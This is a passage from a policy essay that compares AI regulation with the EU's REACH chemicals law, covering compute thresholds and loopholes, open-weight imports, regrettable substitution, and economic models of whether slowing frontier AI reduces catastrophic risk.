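The disclosure also casts doubt on outside counts. Kaplan said public estimates of the company's training computation have typically been too high. An Epoch AI update cited in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) listed 30 models above 10^25 operations by early 2025, while the figures CSIS reports for May 2026 add up to only about 18. Outsiders can't physically measure a training run, but an authority with REACH's powers could ask for the purchase and production records.

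Companies can avoid thresholds under both systems by splitting their activity. Importers can divide a chemical among themselves so that each stays below a tonne, and a developer can divide its training into an original run and later fine-tuning. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* proposes counting fine-tuning when it exceeds 15% of the original computation. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and fine-tuned with another 2 × 10^25 would then cross the 10^26 threshold, because the fine-tuning is 22% of the original. One fine-tuned with 1.2 × 10^25 would not, because the fine-tuning is only 13%, even though the total is also above 10^26. The rule would spare small companies, since fine-tuning a model from a $100 million run would have to cost more than $15 million to count.

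Thresholds could become even less useful. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that nearly every major AI regulation assumes that models become more capable through larger pretraining runs, and that recent events have undermined this assumption. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed using pretraining loss instead, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Kaplan is willing to share such figures but points out that the measure doesn't cover reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, so a limit based on it would push developers to rely more on that stage.

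Imperfect thresholds exempt some capable models from AI laws, so these laws hinder innovation less than REACH does but also provide less protection.

### Imports and downloads

Under REACH, someone inside the EU is responsible for almost every imported chemical. If the foreign maker has not arranged a registration, the importer must file one, and inspectors can open the container. The system still works badly, as the inspections of imported mixtures showed.

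Unlike chemicals, open-weight models don't have to be physically shipped into the EU. A developer elsewhere can publish the weights online, and anyone in Europe can download them within hours. The AI Act applies to the developer if it places the model on the European market, but officials may have no practical way to fine a company with no staff or sales there. A recall also can't retrieve copies that people have already saved.

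American state laws don't even have an equivalent of an importer. CSIS notes that California and New York put duties only on model developers, whereas SB 1047 would also have covered companies that rent out computing power. A cloud company that hosts a foreign open-weight model for customers in California therefore does not have to file a report in the developer's place.

The other gap in REACH is imported articles made with chemicals that European firms need permission to use. Similarly, a foreign software company could write its code with an undocumented model and export the program to Europe. The foreign company's advantage seems small today, because most documented models are also on sale to European companies. That advantage would grow if developers began withholding their best models from Europe to avoid the rules.

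Foreign competition could therefore make AI rules more harmful to the firms they cover than REACH was. But a foreign developer can avoid the rules only by doing without European customers and offices, and the leading American companies want both.

### What would a safer substitute be?

The best evidence that REACH changed the direction of innovation is about replacing listed chemicals. A good substitute for DEHP softens PVC as well as DEHP did and doesn't harm reproduction, so the useful property can be separated from the dangerous one. In an AI model, they are often the same ability. A model that finds software vulnerabilities helps a company fix its program and also helps a criminal attack it.

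Substitution is easier to imagine in a few areas. A developer could leave papers on making pathogens more contagious out of the training data, and the model would be almost as useful to a customer who wants help with accounts. A hospital could use a narrow model that reads scans instead of a general agent with access to its network. Within a company, the equivalent would be moving researchers and computing power from making models more capable to making them safer.

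Regrettable substitution could plausibly happen with AI too. If a law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a company can train an equally dangerous model just below that threshold. If the law limits pretraining loss, a company can shift training to reinforcement learning, as Kaplan fears. Chemicals regulators reduce this problem by listing whole families of similar substances. The equivalent for AI would be to regulate abilities, such as carrying out a cyberattack without help, however the model was trained.

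No AI law has a true equivalent of the Candidate List. The closest is the AI Office's power to designate an individual model as having systemic risk. Companies' danger levels resemble a list of hazards, but each company defines its own levels and decides when a model has reached one.

A list of named AI models would soon be out of date. The restriction on DEHP took effect almost 12 years after the chemical was first listed, and an AI model would have dozens of successors in that time. A list of dangerous abilities would stay current for longer, but the authorities would need reliable tests for those abilities.

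The chemical evidence is a weaker guide to AI regulation because AI laws have copied the registration part of REACH but not its list. Nobody has shown that registration alone improved chemical safety as much as registration and the list did together.

### Two ways to read the record

One argument that AI laws are unlikely to slow research much is that REACH was more burdensome, and neither the patent data nor the surveys showed a large fall in research. REACH covered more than 20,000 substances and thousands of small companies with thin margins, and the dossier could cost as much as a year's sales. AI developers are richer, already did most of the required work voluntarily, and spend a small share of their budgets on compliance.

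Nobody prominent seems to make this argument from REACH itself, but some make its claim about costs. The Future Society concluded that stricter duties at 10^24 operations and above would not hinder innovation. Belfield makes a similar point about documents filed before training.

The opposing case starts with two objections, that the REACH studies had little ability to detect effects and that regulators enforced the law leniently. The cost comparison also leaves out time, which matters far more in AI than in chemicals. And a lighter rule can turn into an approval rule, as American drug law did in 1962. The Senate draft that would let the government block unsafe models would be a step in that direction.

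Technology groups hold versions of this view, though their arguments are about thresholds and compliance costs, not chemicals. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed SB 53, according to a California Assembly committee analysis, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless it was amended.

For current AI documentation laws, the argument that they won't do much harm to innovation is stronger than the argument that they will, because they cost very little and don't restrict research. That argument is much weaker for a law that makes companies wait before releasing a model. REACH registration involves a wait of about three weeks, so the right evidence for judging such a law comes from drugs and medical devices instead.

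### Is slowing down a cost?

Both readings treat slower progress as a loss. Some people think that slowing the most capable AI would be a benefit, even if it had large downsides. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, thinks that AI-driven progress at the current pace would probably end in human extinction, and suggests that governments could stop the developers or that developers could stop themselves. Amodei wants to use a slower pace to work on safety. Cotra, who works at METR, reads METR's report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Cotra also warns that simply extending the trend would lead to superintelligence within a year.

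Others point to what people lose by waiting, or doubt that waiting makes them safer. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) surveys the economic research. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that faster technological development can lower the total risk if staying at the current level of technology is also dangerous. Gans finds that faster adoption is generally better when society learns about a technology by using it, while Acemoglu and Lensman favour gradual adoption when society learns about the risks over time. The disagreement is largely about whether people learn to make AI safe by waiting or by using it.

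Gan models two kinds of risk. "Step risk" comes from each gain in capability, however long it takes, and "state risk" builds up every month that a dangerous model exists. Slowing down gives safety research more time before each step but adds months of state risk. In his scenario, a company at full speed uses 50% of its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers, and reaches the most advanced level after 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe.

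In this model, halving the share of computing power that goes to capability research slows that research by only 29%, because research speed depends on the square root of computing power. The total supply of computing power is also growing quickly, so the company would reach the end point after about 22 months instead of 18.

Gan also considers moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on. If customers gave up the equivalent of about two months of services, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 51%. If it started at 25%, it would fall to 14%. These figures follow from assumptions about how dangerous AI is and how well safety research works, so they don't show what the real risks are. The model is useful for showing what a delay must provide to reduce risk, which is either more safety research or more time for that research before each new capability.

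A law that delays only a model's release does not slow work on the next one, unless the company uses the wait for safety work. Customers get the model four weeks later, but researchers go on using it to build its successor. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration, which makes this internal use more important. People who want to slow AI for safety would therefore need rules on training or on the use of computing power. Anyone who fears slower progress has more reason to worry about those rules than about a report due on release day.
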